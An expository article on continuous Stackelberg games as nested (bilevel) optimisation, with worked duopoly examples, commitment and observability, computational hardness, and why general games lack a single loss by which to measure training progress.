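# Continuous Stackelberg games as nested optimisation, and the leader's loss as a measure of progress

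## Two players, two losses and the order of play

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice. A second player, the follower, sees that choice and then picks whatever is best for itself. The leader can be a dominant firm with a smaller rival, for example, or a government setting policy that businesses respond to. In a continuous Stackelberg game, the choices are real numbers or long lists of them, such as a quantity of goods, a probability or the weights of a neural network. If the leader can predict the follower's answer, it only has to decide its own choice, so its problem becomes a minimisation with a second minimisation nested inside it.

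### Origins

The oldest example is a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed it in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (English reprint 2008), using two proprietors who each own a spring of mineral water. They choose their quantities at the same time, and each takes the other's quantity as fixed. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book, translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), one firm instead knows how the other will react and plans accordingly. The economist Eric Maskin has credited this model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, the later idea that a player's plan should still be the best one at every point the game might reach.

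The idea returned in the 1970s in two fields. Basar and Olsder (1980) trace its entry into control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, to papers by Chen and Cruz in 1972 and by Simaan and Cruz in 1973. Bracken and McGill reached the same structure through mathematical programming, without starting from games. Their 1973 paper, *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, dealt with problems whose constraints contain other optimisation problems. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, treat game theory and mathematical programming as the two roots of what is now called bilevel optimisation. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe models for border security, for paying farmers to use less fertiliser, and for tuning the settings of learning algorithms.

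Machine-learning researchers began using the leader-follower view in about 2017, at first mainly for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, imitates real data, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the originals. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff's *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) cites "unrolled" GANs as a notable early case, because that method runs several discriminator updates in an inner loop. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar's *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to programs that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. More recent work concerns language models. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats training on human preferences as a sequential game, and *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) lists other Stackelberg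 formulations for removing toxic output and defending models against jailbreaks.

### Parameters, losses and best responses

The two players are A and B, with A as the leader wherever the order of play matters. In the notation of Rajeswaran and colleagues, A controls the parameters θ_A and B controls the parameters θ_B. Each player has a loss, a number it tries to minimise, written L_A(θ_A, θ_B) for A and L_B(θ_A, θ_B) for B. Economists more often use a profit or utility to be maximised, which is equivalent to a loss with the sign reversed. The situation is a game because each loss depends on both sets of parameters, so A's loss can rise when B changes θ_B, even if θ_A stays the same.

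Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, the vector containing the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The method repeats this step until the gradient is zero or something else stops the process.

A best response is a choice that minimises a player's own loss while the other player's choice stays fixed. For the follower,

θ_B*(θ_A) = the θ_B that minimises L_B(θ_A, θ_B).

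Some losses leave the follower with several equally good answers, or with none. The definitions below assume exactly one.

Games also differ in how the two losses relate. In a zero-sum game L_A + L_B = 0, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The same is true if the losses sum to any other constant. A general-sum game assumes no such relation, and the players' interests may partly agree. The general case matters even for systems that look purely adversarial. Fiez and colleagues note that designers often add terms to the generator's or the discriminator's loss to improve training, and the two losses then no longer sum to zero.

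### A duopoly in loss form

A version of Cournot's market small enough to solve by hand will serve as the running example. Firm A produces a quantity a and firm B a quantity b of the same good, at no cost. The price falls as total output rises and equals 1 − a − b. Each firm's loss is its profit with a minus sign:

L_A = −(1 − a − b)a

L_B = −(1 − a − b)b

To find B's best response, hold a fixed and differentiate L_B with respect to b. The slope is −(1 − a − 2b), which is zero when b = (1 − a)/2. The second derivative is 2, a positive number, so this point is a minimum and the only one. The same steps with the letters exchanged give A's best response:

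b*(a) = (1 − a)/2

a*(b) = (1 − b)/2

These formulas hold for quantities between 0 and 1. In that range, each firm responds to an increase in its rival's output by cutting its own by half as much. If the rival produced more than 1, the price would be negative whatever the firm produced, so its best response would be to produce nothing.

The game is general-sum because the two losses add up to −(1 − a − b)(a + b), which varies with total output. The firms share an interest in keeping total output from rising too far.

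### Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg equilibrium

When the players choose simultaneously, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Writing the pair as (θ̂_A, θ̂_B), the definition has two conditions:

L_A(θ̂_A, θ̂_B) ≤ L_A(θ_A, θ̂_B) for every θ_A

L_B(θ̂_A, θ̂_B) ≤ L_B(θ̂_A, θ_B) for every θ_B

In other words, each choice is a best response to the other. In the duopoly, this means a = (1 − b)/2 and b = (1 − a)/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = (1 + a)/4, so a and b are both 1/3. The price is 1/3 and each firm's loss is −1/9. Economists call this the Cournot point. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, derives it for any linear price p₀ − αq and any unit cost c below p₀. Each firm then produces (p₀ − c)/(3α) and earns (p₀ − c)²/(9α). The duopoly here has p₀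 − c = 1 and α = 1.

The firms can converge to this point by taking turns to respond. If B starts at zero, A produces 1/2. B answers with 1/4, A moves to 3/8, B to 5/16, and every step halves the remaining distance to 1/3. Both firms would be better off if each produced 1/4, which would raise the price to 1/2 and lower each loss from −1/9 to −1/8. But A's best response to 1/4 is 3/8, so this arrangement does not last if each firm minimises its own loss.

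When the players move in order, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader, A, chooses the θ_A that minimises L_A(θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A)), its own loss given the follower's best response, and the follower, B, then plays that response. Unlike a player in a Nash equilibrium, the leader accounts for how the other player will respond when it considers a change. Suppose A considers raising its output from 1/3 to 0.4. In simultaneous play, B's output stays at 1/3 and A's loss worsens from about −0.111 to about −0.107. If A moves first, B sees the 0.4 and cuts its output to 0.3. The price is then 0.3, A's loss improves to −0.12, and B's loss worsens to −0.09.

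The order of play does not always matter this much. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, where players may randomise, the leader's best commitments are exactly its Nash strategies. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In continuous games without that structure, Stackelberg and Nash solutions can differ. Fiez and colleagues showed that even in zero-sum games, when both players run gradient descent at once, they can settle at local Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.

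### What the order of play assumes

The leader's advantage rests on commitment. Conitzer illustrates this with a small game, given here as losses, the leader's first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |

Up gives the leader a loss one unit lower than Down does, whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play, the follower can work this out and plays Left, so both players have a loss of −1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower does better by playing Right, and the leader's loss is −2. Announcing Down without committing to it doesn't help, because the follower knows the leader would still do better by switching to Up at the last moment.

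The leader can do better by committing to a probability, which turns this table into a continuous game. If it plays Down with probability 0.51, the follower still does better by playing Right, and the leader's expected loss is −2.49. As the probability falls towards one half, the loss approaches −2.5. This requires the follower to see the probability but not the action drawn from it. If the follower sees the action before moving, the leader cannot get its loss below −2.

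The duopoly has the same weakness. Once B has settled on 0.3 in answer to A's 0.4, A would prefer to drop back to 0.35, its own best response to 0.3, so A truly leads only if it can no longer change its output at that stage. The problem grows when play extends over time. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, observed that a leader who can recompute its plan partway through will generally depart from the original if that lowers its remaining loss. It may therefore never carry out the later parts of the plan it announced. His remedy was to work backwards from the last stage and let the leader consider only plans that it would still want to follow when the time came.

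In machine learning the programmer sets the order of play, usually by making the players learn at different speeds. Fiez and colleagues require the leader to learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower has time to approach its best response before the leader has moved far. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses two copies of a small language model as leader and follower, and sets the follower's learning rate at 2.5 times the leader's, a fairly mild difference in speed.

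The follower must also observe the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's move eliminates the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower expects one definite quantity from the leader, and noise can produce any signal whatever quantity the leader chooses. The follower then attributes an unexpected signal to noise and produces what it had planned. Because the leader cannot influence the follower's quantity, the leader's best choice is the one from simultaneous play.

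Later work suggests that the leader's advantage is less fragile than this. Bagwell's argument covers equilibria in which nobody randomises, and van Damme and Hurkens (1997) found a randomised equilibrium of his game in which the leader keeps an advantage. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, studied a duopoly with continuous quantities in which the signal always falls within a narrow band around the true quantity. They considered sequential equilibria, which rule out badly reasoned replies even to signals the follower did not expect. If the band is narrow enough, the leader's expected profit in every such equilibrium is at least its profit under perfect observation, minus an arbitrarily small margin. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test with four versions of a game close to Bagwell's, each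 with a different signal quality, in which the behaviour of experienced players did not support his prediction.

Noise of this kind is rarely a problem inside a training program, which can copy the leader's output to the follower exactly. But it matters whether the follower receives the leader's distribution or a single draw from it. In Conitzer's game, that difference changes the leader's payoff by half a unit. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, the follower's instructions include the leader's actual response to a prompt, so the follower receives only one draw.

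The leader needs to know the follower's loss, or at least how the follower will respond. Cruz notes that the follower may not know the leader's loss, since it only has to see the leader's strategy and minimise its own loss. When one engineer writes both losses, the leader's requirement is easy to meet, although finding the best response may still take a lot of computation. With large pretrained models, the requirement can be impossible to meet. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a system for guiding drones, has a fixed vision-language model as leader and a second large model, which turns images and instructions into actions, as follower. Its designers could neither differentiate the follower's best response nor query it, so they updated the two players in alternation and fitted the follower to the leader's current instructions.

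The knowledge assumption also allows a reading in which the second player need not exist. Salas describes a bilevel problem as possibly "only the leader's problem", where the follower's minimisation is the leader's model of how its surroundings will react. The duopoly is then firm A's problem alone, and the formula b*(a) = (1 − a)/2 contains everything A needs to know about B.

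## Turning the game into a nested minimisation

A leader that can predict the follower's answer to every possible choice can remove the follower's parameters from its own problem. With A as leader, Rajeswaran and colleagues write the game as

minimise L_A(θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A)) over θ_A,

where θ_B*(θ_A) = the θ that minimises L_B(θ_A, θ).

The second line constrains the first. A may choose any θ_A, but must pair it with B's best response to it. In bilevel optimisation, A's minimisation is the upper-level problem and B's is the lower-level problem.

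### Substituting the follower's answer

To carry out the reduction, first solve the follower's problem for every θ_A, treating θ_A as a constant. The result is the function θ_B*(θ_A). Inserting it into L_A gives the reduced loss

F(θ_A) = L_A(θ_A, θ_B*(θ_A)).

The follower's parameters still affect F, but θ_A now determines them, so the leader only has to minimise F over θ_A. Evaluating θ_B* at the minimising θ_A then gives the follower's half of the solution.

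In the duopoly, B's best response is b*(a) = (1 − a)/2. If A produces a, the price is therefore 1 − a − (1 − a)/2, which equals (1 − a)/2, and A's reduced loss is

F(a) = −a(1 − a)/2.

The slope of F is −(1 − 2a)/2, which is zero at a = 1/2. The second derivative is 1, so this is a minimum. At this point A's loss is −1/8, B produces 1/4, the price is 1/4 and B's loss is −1/16. A would not choose an output above 1, because the price would be negative and A would do better by producing nothing. The table gives both firms' losses for several choices of a, with B always playing its best response.

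| A's output a | B's output b*(a) | Price | A's loss F(a) | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 1/3 (Nash) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 (Stackelberg) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

For the general market with price p₀ − αq and unit cost c, Salas finds that the leader produces (p₀ − c)/(2α), which is 1.5 times its Cournot quantity, and the follower produces half as much as the leader.

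A must substitute B's formula for b into L_A before minimising. If A instead minimised L_A with b fixed, which gives a = (1 − b)/2, and then inserted B's formula, it would get a = 1/3, the Nash equilibrium. The two calculations differ only in whether A treats b as a constant or as a function of a.

### Why the leader does no worse than at a Nash equilibrium

In the duopoly, leading improves A's loss from −1/9 to −1/8. If the follower always has exactly one best response and F has a minimum, leading can never make A's loss worse than at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Let (θ̂_A, θ̂_B) be any Nash equilibrium. By definition, θ̂_B minimises B's loss when A plays θ̂_A. B has only one best response, so θ̂_B must be θ_B*(θ̂_A). A's loss at the Nash equilibrium is therefore

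L_A(θ̂_A, θ̂_B) = L_A(θ̂_A, θ_B*(θ̂_A)) = F(θ̂_A).

This is one of the values of F, so the minimum of F cannot be higher. A leader can always commit to its Nash choice and get its Nash loss, and it may find a choice with a lower loss.

Fiez and colleagues state this as a known result and compare the leader's loss with its lowest loss at any Nash equilibrium, since the game may have several. The proof doesn't assume that A is best responding to B, so the leader does at least as well as at any pair of choices where B is best responding, even if A would want to deviate in simultaneous play. The proof does assume that B has a single best response, and the conclusion can fail when B has several.

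von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the comparison to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and neither player gains by ignoring the advice. Suppose the mediator recommends an action to the follower. The follower can then work out how likely each of the leader's actions is, and the recommended action is a best response to those probabilities. The leader's average loss in the correlated equilibrium is an average over all such recommendations. A leader who can commit to probabilities can pick the recommendation with the lowest loss and commit to the probabilities that go with it. Ties aside, the follower then plays the recommended action and the leader's loss is no higher than the average. In an earlier report, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment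 to mixed strategies*, found that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in all but exceptional finite games.

### Why the follower may lose or gain

These results compare leading with moving simultaneously. They don't imply that the follower is worse off, or that leading is better than following. The leader minimises F, which depends on the follower's loss only through the response b*, so the leader's departure from its Nash choice can either help or hurt the follower.

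In the quantity duopoly, B does worse when A leads. A raises its output from 1/3 to 1/2, which lowers the price B can get, and B's loss rises from −1/9 to −1/16. Total output rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and the firms' combined profit falls from 2/9 to 3/16.

If the firms choose prices instead of quantities, the follower can gain. Let a and b now be the prices of two similar products, and suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, again at no cost:

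L_A = −a(1 − a + b)

L_B = −b(1 − b + a)

B's best response is b*(a) = (1 + a)/2. In simultaneous play, both firms charge 1 and each has a loss of −1. With A as leader, the reduced loss is F(a) = −a(3 − a)/2, which has a minimum of −9/8 at a = 3/2. B then charges 5/4 and has a loss of −25/16. Both firms gain from A's leadership because A's higher price sends customers to B and encourages B to raise its own price. B gains more than A because its rival charges 3/2, while A's rival charges only 5/4, and because B can respond optimally to A's price. Each firm would therefore rather follow than lead in this market, unlike in the quantity game, where each would rather lead.

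The two examples fit a pattern that von Stengel (2010) proved for a class of symmetric duopolies in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*. If the game has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium and each player's best-response payoff is monotonic in the rival's choice, the follower does either better than the leader or worse than in simultaneous play.

Followers can also gain from the leader's commitment in games that look like pure conflict. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets of resources among several battlefields. In the lottery version, a player's chance of winning a battlefield is its share of the resources spent there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives an example where the leader's optimal commitment raises the follower's payoff, which is possible because the players may value the battlefields differently. The paper also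 gives exact conditions under which the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide and the leader gains nothing by committing.

### Exchanging the roles

If B leads, the function to minimise is L_B(θ_A*(θ_B), θ_B), so the variables, the outer loss and the inner problem all change. This is hard to see in the duopoly because the firms are identical, so swapping their roles only swaps the quantities 1/2 and 1/4.

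Conitzer's table game shows the difference more clearly. When the row player leads and can commit to probabilities, it can bring its loss as close to −2.5 as it likes. When the column player leads, the row player answers both Left and Right with Up, because Up is always better for it. The column player's reduced loss is then −1 for Left and 0 for Right, so it chooses Left, and both players get the same −1 they would get in simultaneous play. Committing doesn't help the column player because it doesn't change what the row player does.

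The choice of leader can also change how hard the problem is to solve, since the leader needs an accurate solution to the follower's problem at every step. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' application to reinforcement learning, one player plans and the other fits a model of the environment. Either can lead, and each choice gives a different family of algorithms.

### Min-max problems

In a zero-sum game L_B = −L_A, so the follower minimises its own loss by making the leader's loss as large as possible. The reduced loss becomes

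F(θ_A) = the maximum of L_A(θ_A, θ_B) over θ_B,

and the leader's problem is to minimise this maximum. Min-max problems are therefore Stackelberg games with opposed losses, which is why Rajeswaran and colleagues call Stackelberg games a "generalization of min-max games". Salas's example is a defender who decides how often to guard each of several targets, facing an attacker who watches for many days before choosing one. Ties cause no trouble in this case. If the attacker has several best responses, they all maximise the defender's loss and so they all give it the same value.

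The order of play does not matter in finite zero-sum games where the players may randomise, but it can matter in continuous ones. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it as immaterial in zero-sum games, without this distinction. Suppose A and B choose numbers a and b between 0 and 1, with L_A = (a − b)² and L_B = −(a − b)², so A wants to be close to B and B wants to be far from A. If A leads, its best choice is 1/2, B moves to 0 or 1, and A's loss is 1/4. If B leads, A copies B's number and its loss is 0. Without randomisation, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because A would always move to B's number and B would then move away. If B may commit to a probability distribution and A sees only that distribution, B can choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. A's expected loss is then at least 1/4, and the order of play no longer matters.

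### Three readings of the same equations

Salas lists three interpretations of the nested problem. In the hierarchical interpretation, which is von Stackelberg's own, the leader knows more than the follower. The sequential interpretation emphasises who moves first, which connects the problem to games played on a tree and to subgame perfect equilibrium. The third needs only one decision-maker.

All three readings lead to the same F, but they rest on different assumptions. The sequential reading assumes that the leader commits to a choice and the follower observes it. With a single decision-maker, neither assumption is needed, but the inner minimisation must predict the response accurately. In Salas's road-toll problem, for example, a regulator sets tolls and many drivers then spread themselves over the network. The model represents the drivers with one minimisation of total travel cost, although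 no single driver carries it out. If the drivers behave differently from the model's prediction, the regulator can find the exact minimum of F and still set poor tolls.

Conitzer argues that the leader's commitment problem is worth studying directly, even though committing to probabilities corresponds to a subgame perfect equilibrium of a larger sequential game.

### Why the reduced problem can still be hard

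Replacing the two losses with a single function F gives the problem a more familiar form but does not make it easy to solve. Each evaluation of F requires solving the follower's problem in full, and F can have an awkward shape even when both losses are simple.

Suppose the follower chooses b as large as possible subject to b ≤ 1 + a and b ≤ 1 − a, and the leader wants b to be small. In loss form, L_A = b and L_B = −b, so both losses and both constraints are linear. The follower picks the smaller of the two limits, which gives

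F(a) = 1 − |a|.

The graph of F is a tent with its peak at a = 0. If the leader can choose a between −1 and 0.5, F has a local minimum at each end of the interval. Its value is 0 at −1, the global minimum, and 0.5 at 0.5. A leader that starts at a = 0.2 and moves downhill stops at 0.5, because any small step back increases its loss. In an ordinary linear minimisation over an interval, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

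The set of permitted choices can also split into disconnected pieces. If the leader must also keep b at or below 0.5, it can choose only values of a from −1 to −0.5, or a = 0.5 exactly. Pujara and Sinha identify non-convex and disconnected regions of this kind as a main source of difficulty in bilevel problems.

The tent problem is still easy to solve by comparing two cases. If the limit b = 1 + a binds, the best the leader can do is 0, and if b = 1 − a binds, the best it can do is 0.5. But a follower with m constraints can have up to 2^m combinations of binding constraints. The branch-and-bound method that Salas describes arranges these combinations in a tree and skips branches that cannot improve on the best solution so far, but in the worst case it still visits exponentially many branches.

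No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because linear bilevel problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Pujara and Sinha report a proof that linear bilevel problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but that conclusion holds only if P ≠ NP, as Salas states.

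Salas proves the hardness by following Ben-Ayed and Blair's 1990 strategy, which rewrites a knapsack problem as a linear bilevel problem. In this version of the knapsack problem, one chooses from a list of whole numbers w₁, …, w_n a subset with the largest possible total that does not exceed a limit. This is NP-hard because each number must be included whole or left out, and it would be easy if fractions were allowed.

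The reduction lets the leader choose fractions but penalises them through the follower's response. For each number w_i on the list, the leader picks a_i between 0 and 1, keeping the total of the w_i a_i within the limit. The follower then makes each b_i as large as possible subject to b_i ≤ a_i and b_i ≤ 1 − a_i. The resulting b_i is the smaller of a_i and 1 − a_i, another tent, which is zero only if a_i is 0 or 1. The leader maximises the total of the w_i a_i minus a large constant M times the total of the b_i. All the objectives and constraints are linear. Salas assumes that the largest number on the list is at least 2 and shows that if M is greater than the square of that number, every optimal solution has each a_i equal to 0 or 1 and therefore solves the knapsack problem.

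For example, suppose the numbers are 3 and 5, the limit is 6, and M = 26. Including all of the 3 and 0.6 of the 5 reaches the limit exactly, but the follower then sets b₂ = 0.4, which gives a penalty of 10.4 and a leader's score of −4.4. Including only the 5 gives a score of 5, the best possible. A fast method for linear bilevel problems would quickly find the best selection for a list of any length.

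NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many particular problems are much easier, as the duopoly shows. But problems without constraints or corners can also be difficult. Let g be any smooth function, and set L_B = (b − g(a))² and L_A = b. For each a, the follower's loss is a parabola in b with a unique minimum at b = g(a). Substituting this into L_A gives the reduced loss F(a) = g(a). The follower's unique best response therefore makes F well defined, but F may still be non-convex, with as many local minima as g.

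F can also jump. In Conitzer's game, let q be the probability with which the leader plays Down. If q is above one half, the follower plays Right and the leader's loss is −3 + q. If q is below one half, the follower plays Left and the loss is −1 + q. The leader's loss therefore jumps from about −2.5 to about −0.5 as q falls below one half, so its best commitments are right next to its worst. Garrido-Merchán plots the same curve with one unit added to the leader's payoffs and attributes the whole gain from commitment to randomising, although two thirds of it comes from committing to Down with certainty.

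Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) proved in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that two smooth losses, with no constraints on the follower, can produce almost any reduced loss, including discontinuous ones. The main requirement is lower semicontinuity, which means roughly that at a jump the function takes the lower value. The proof uses Whitney's theorem that every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. For a target function f, the follower is given a smooth loss that is zero on and above the graph of f and positive below it. Every b at or above f(a) is then a best response. If the leader's loss is b and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the follower picks b = f(a), so the reduced loss is f.

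Restricting the losses to polynomials does not remove the problem. Bolte and colleagues found that polynomial bilevel problems are hard for a class one level above NP. When the follower's problem is non-convex, even checking a proposed solution is difficult, because it requires showing that no other b would give the follower a lower loss. Linear problems avoid the extra level above NP, since their yes-or-no version is in NP, according to a 2023 result by Buchheim that Salas cites.

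For this reason, much work on bilevel methods in machine learning assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If the losses are also smooth, the best response is unique and varies smoothly with θ_A, so F has a gradient that the leader can descend. Even then, F may have several local minima, as in the example with g, and gradient descent may stop at one far from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

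## Why a general game has no single loss to watch

When a program minimises a single loss, the loss itself shows whether training is working. Let f be the loss, θ the parameters and α the step size. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − α∇f(θ), where ∇f is the gradient of f. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

f(θ − α∇f) ≤ f(θ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f‖²,

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. For any α below 2/L, f falls at every step until the gradient is zero. With f(a) = a² and α = 0.1, for example, a goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, and f goes from 1 to 0.64 to about 0.41.

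In a game, each player follows the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. Stacking the two gradients gives the vector that drives the joint update:

ξ = (∂L_A/∂θ_A, ∂L_B/∂θ_B)

A's step lowers L_A if B stands still, but B moves too, and its move can raise L_A by more than A's step lowered it. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that without a single objective "there is no way to measure progress". Their example is GANs, where neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality. Rajeswaran and colleagues, in arguing for Stackelberg games, similarly claim that general games have "no single function" for checking whether an algorithm is approaching the equilibrium. This claim is true only of some functions.

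### When one function lies behind both gradients

Suppose that ξ is the gradient of a single function φ. With one parameter per player, this means that ∂L_A/∂a = ∂φ/∂a and ∂L_B/∂b = ∂φ/∂b. Differentiating the first equation by b and the second by a gives the same mixed derivative of φ on the right-hand side both times, so

∂²L_A/∂a∂b = ∂²L_B/∂a∂b.

With many parameters, the same must hold for every pair of them, which means the Jacobian of ξ, the matrix of all its first derivatives, must be symmetric. The converse is also true if the losses are smooth and the players can choose any real numbers. If the Jacobian is symmetric, adding up ξ along a path gives a total that depends only on the path's endpoints, and this total is φ.

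Games with such a function are called potential games, which Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. When the players descend their own losses in a potential game, they jointly descend φ. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, note that a potential function lets one monitor progress and that some methods rely on it to guarantee convergence.

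The duopoly is a potential game. Its stacked gradient is (2a + b − 1, a + 2b − 1), and both cross derivatives equal 1. The potential is

φ = a² + ab + b² − a − b.

When the firms take turns to respond, starting with B at zero, φ falls from −0.25 after the first move to −0.313, −0.328 and −0.332 after the next three, approaching its value of −1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. A's own loss rises and falls over the same four moves, with values of −0.25, −0.125, −0.141 and −0.117.

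A falling potential does not mean that the players are better off. If each firm produced 1/4, both would have lower losses than at the Nash equilibrium, but φ would be higher, at −0.3125. The potential has the same value at the Stackelberg equilibrium, so descending it leads away from both points.

A potential does not require shared interests either. Letcher and colleagues give the zero-sum example L_A = a² + b², L_B = −(a² + b²), whose potential is a² − b². Neither player's choice affects the slope of the other's loss, so both cross derivatives are zero. Monderer and Shapley's original definition is slightly wider than the one above because it allows each loss to be multiplied by its own positive constant before the comparison. But no positive constants can make two cross derivatives of opposite sign equal.

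A Jacobian that isn't symmetric can still be split at each point into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. If the Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. In such a game, players taking infinitesimal steps keep the length of ξ constant. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, therefore overstate the work of Letcher and colleagues when they describe it as showing that every game is such a sum.

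A smooth Jacobian that is antisymmetric everywhere must be constant, so adding a Hamiltonian game to a potential game can only produce a Jacobian whose antisymmetric part is constant. If L_A = ab² and L_B = 0, the antisymmetric part varies with b, so this game cannot be split into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

### Circling in the bilinear game

The simplest game without a potential is the bilinear game

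L_A = ab, L_B = −ab.

Its cross derivatives are 1 and −1. The only Nash equilibrium is at a = b = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size α at the same time, a becomes a − αb and b becomes b + αa. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(a − αb)² + (b + αa)² = (1 + α²)(a² + b²).

The cross terms cancel, so every step takes the players further from the equilibrium, however small α is. The table starts at (1, 0) with α = 0.1.

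| Step | a | b | L_A | L_B | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −0.198 | 1.020 |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.883 | 0.504 | −0.504 | 1.105 |
| 20 | −0.453 | 1.007 | −0.456 | 0.456 | 1.220 |
| 30 | −1.148 | 0.175 | −0.201 | 0.201 | 1.348 |
| 40 | −0.810 | −0.913 | 0.739 | −0.739 | 1.489 |

Both losses oscillate around zero, their value at the equilibrium, and the swings slowly grow. Someone watching only L_A between steps 10 and 20 would think A was doing well. One lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and multiplies the squared distance from it by about 1.87. With α = 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many steps and the factor is about 1.06, so smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it.

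With infinitesimally small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. No function of a and b can keep falling all the way round a circle, because it would have to be lower at the end of the lap than at the start, which is the same point. With finite steps, the players spiral outwards, and some functions do fall at every step. One is 1/(1 + a² + b²), but it falls only because the players are getting further from the equilibrium. A falling function is therefore useful as a measure of progress only if lower values correspond to a better outcome.

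*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) studies this game as a toy GAN in which both networks are linear. It shows that if the players take turns, so that B sees A's new choice before it steps, the parameters stay bounded but do not converge. The extragradient method does converge. It computes the gradients at the point where an ordinary step would land, then applies them from the current point. In the bilinear game, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − α² + α⁴, or 0.9901 for α = 0.1. Halving the distance then takes about 140 steps, which is more than two laps around the solution, so both losses keep changing sign even as the players get closer to it.

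If A leads, this game has a single function to watch. Suppose B must choose between −1 and 1. B then chooses 1 when a is positive and −1 when a is negative, so A's reduced loss is F(a) = |a|, whose minimum is at the equilibrium.

### A game in which reasonable algorithms do not converge

The bilinear game has an equilibrium, and the difficulty lies in reaching it. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a game where a better algorithm does not help. With a and b for the two players' choices, the losses are

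L_A = a⁶/6 − a²/2 + ab + g

L_B = b⁶/6 − b²/2 − ab − g

g = ¼ [b⁴/(1 + a²) − a⁴/(1 + b²)].

Each loss consists of terms in the player's own choice plus a zero-sum interaction. Both losses are coercive, meaning they go to infinity as the parameters go to infinity in any direction. If one player controlled all the parameters, a continuous coercive loss would always have a global minimum. When two players each have a coercive loss, there may be no point that is satisfactory for both. Letcher proved that ξ is zero in this game only at a = b = 0. That point is a strict maximum, where each player's loss curves downwards in its own choice, so both players would do better by moving away.

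Letcher's Theorem 1 follows from these facts. Any algorithm that starts somewhere in this game has one of four outcomes:

- The parameters grow without bound and both losses go to infinity.
- The parameters converge to the strict maximum.
- The parameters converge to a point where ξ is not zero, although at least one player could still lower its loss by following its gradient.
- The parameters stay bounded and never settle.

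Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where ξ is zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum. This rules out the second and third outcomes, so a reasonable algorithm must diverge or cycle. The existing methods he tried, including extragradient and competitive gradient descent, cycled in all 1,000 runs with a learning rate of 0.01.

The result answers a question from Schäfer and Anandkumar, whom Letcher quotes. They wanted to extend a convergence proof for single non-convex losses to games, and said a major obstacle was "the identification of a suitable measure of progress". With a single loss, progress can be measured by the value of the loss, but in a game, they noted, even the length of the gradient cannot be expected to fall steadily.

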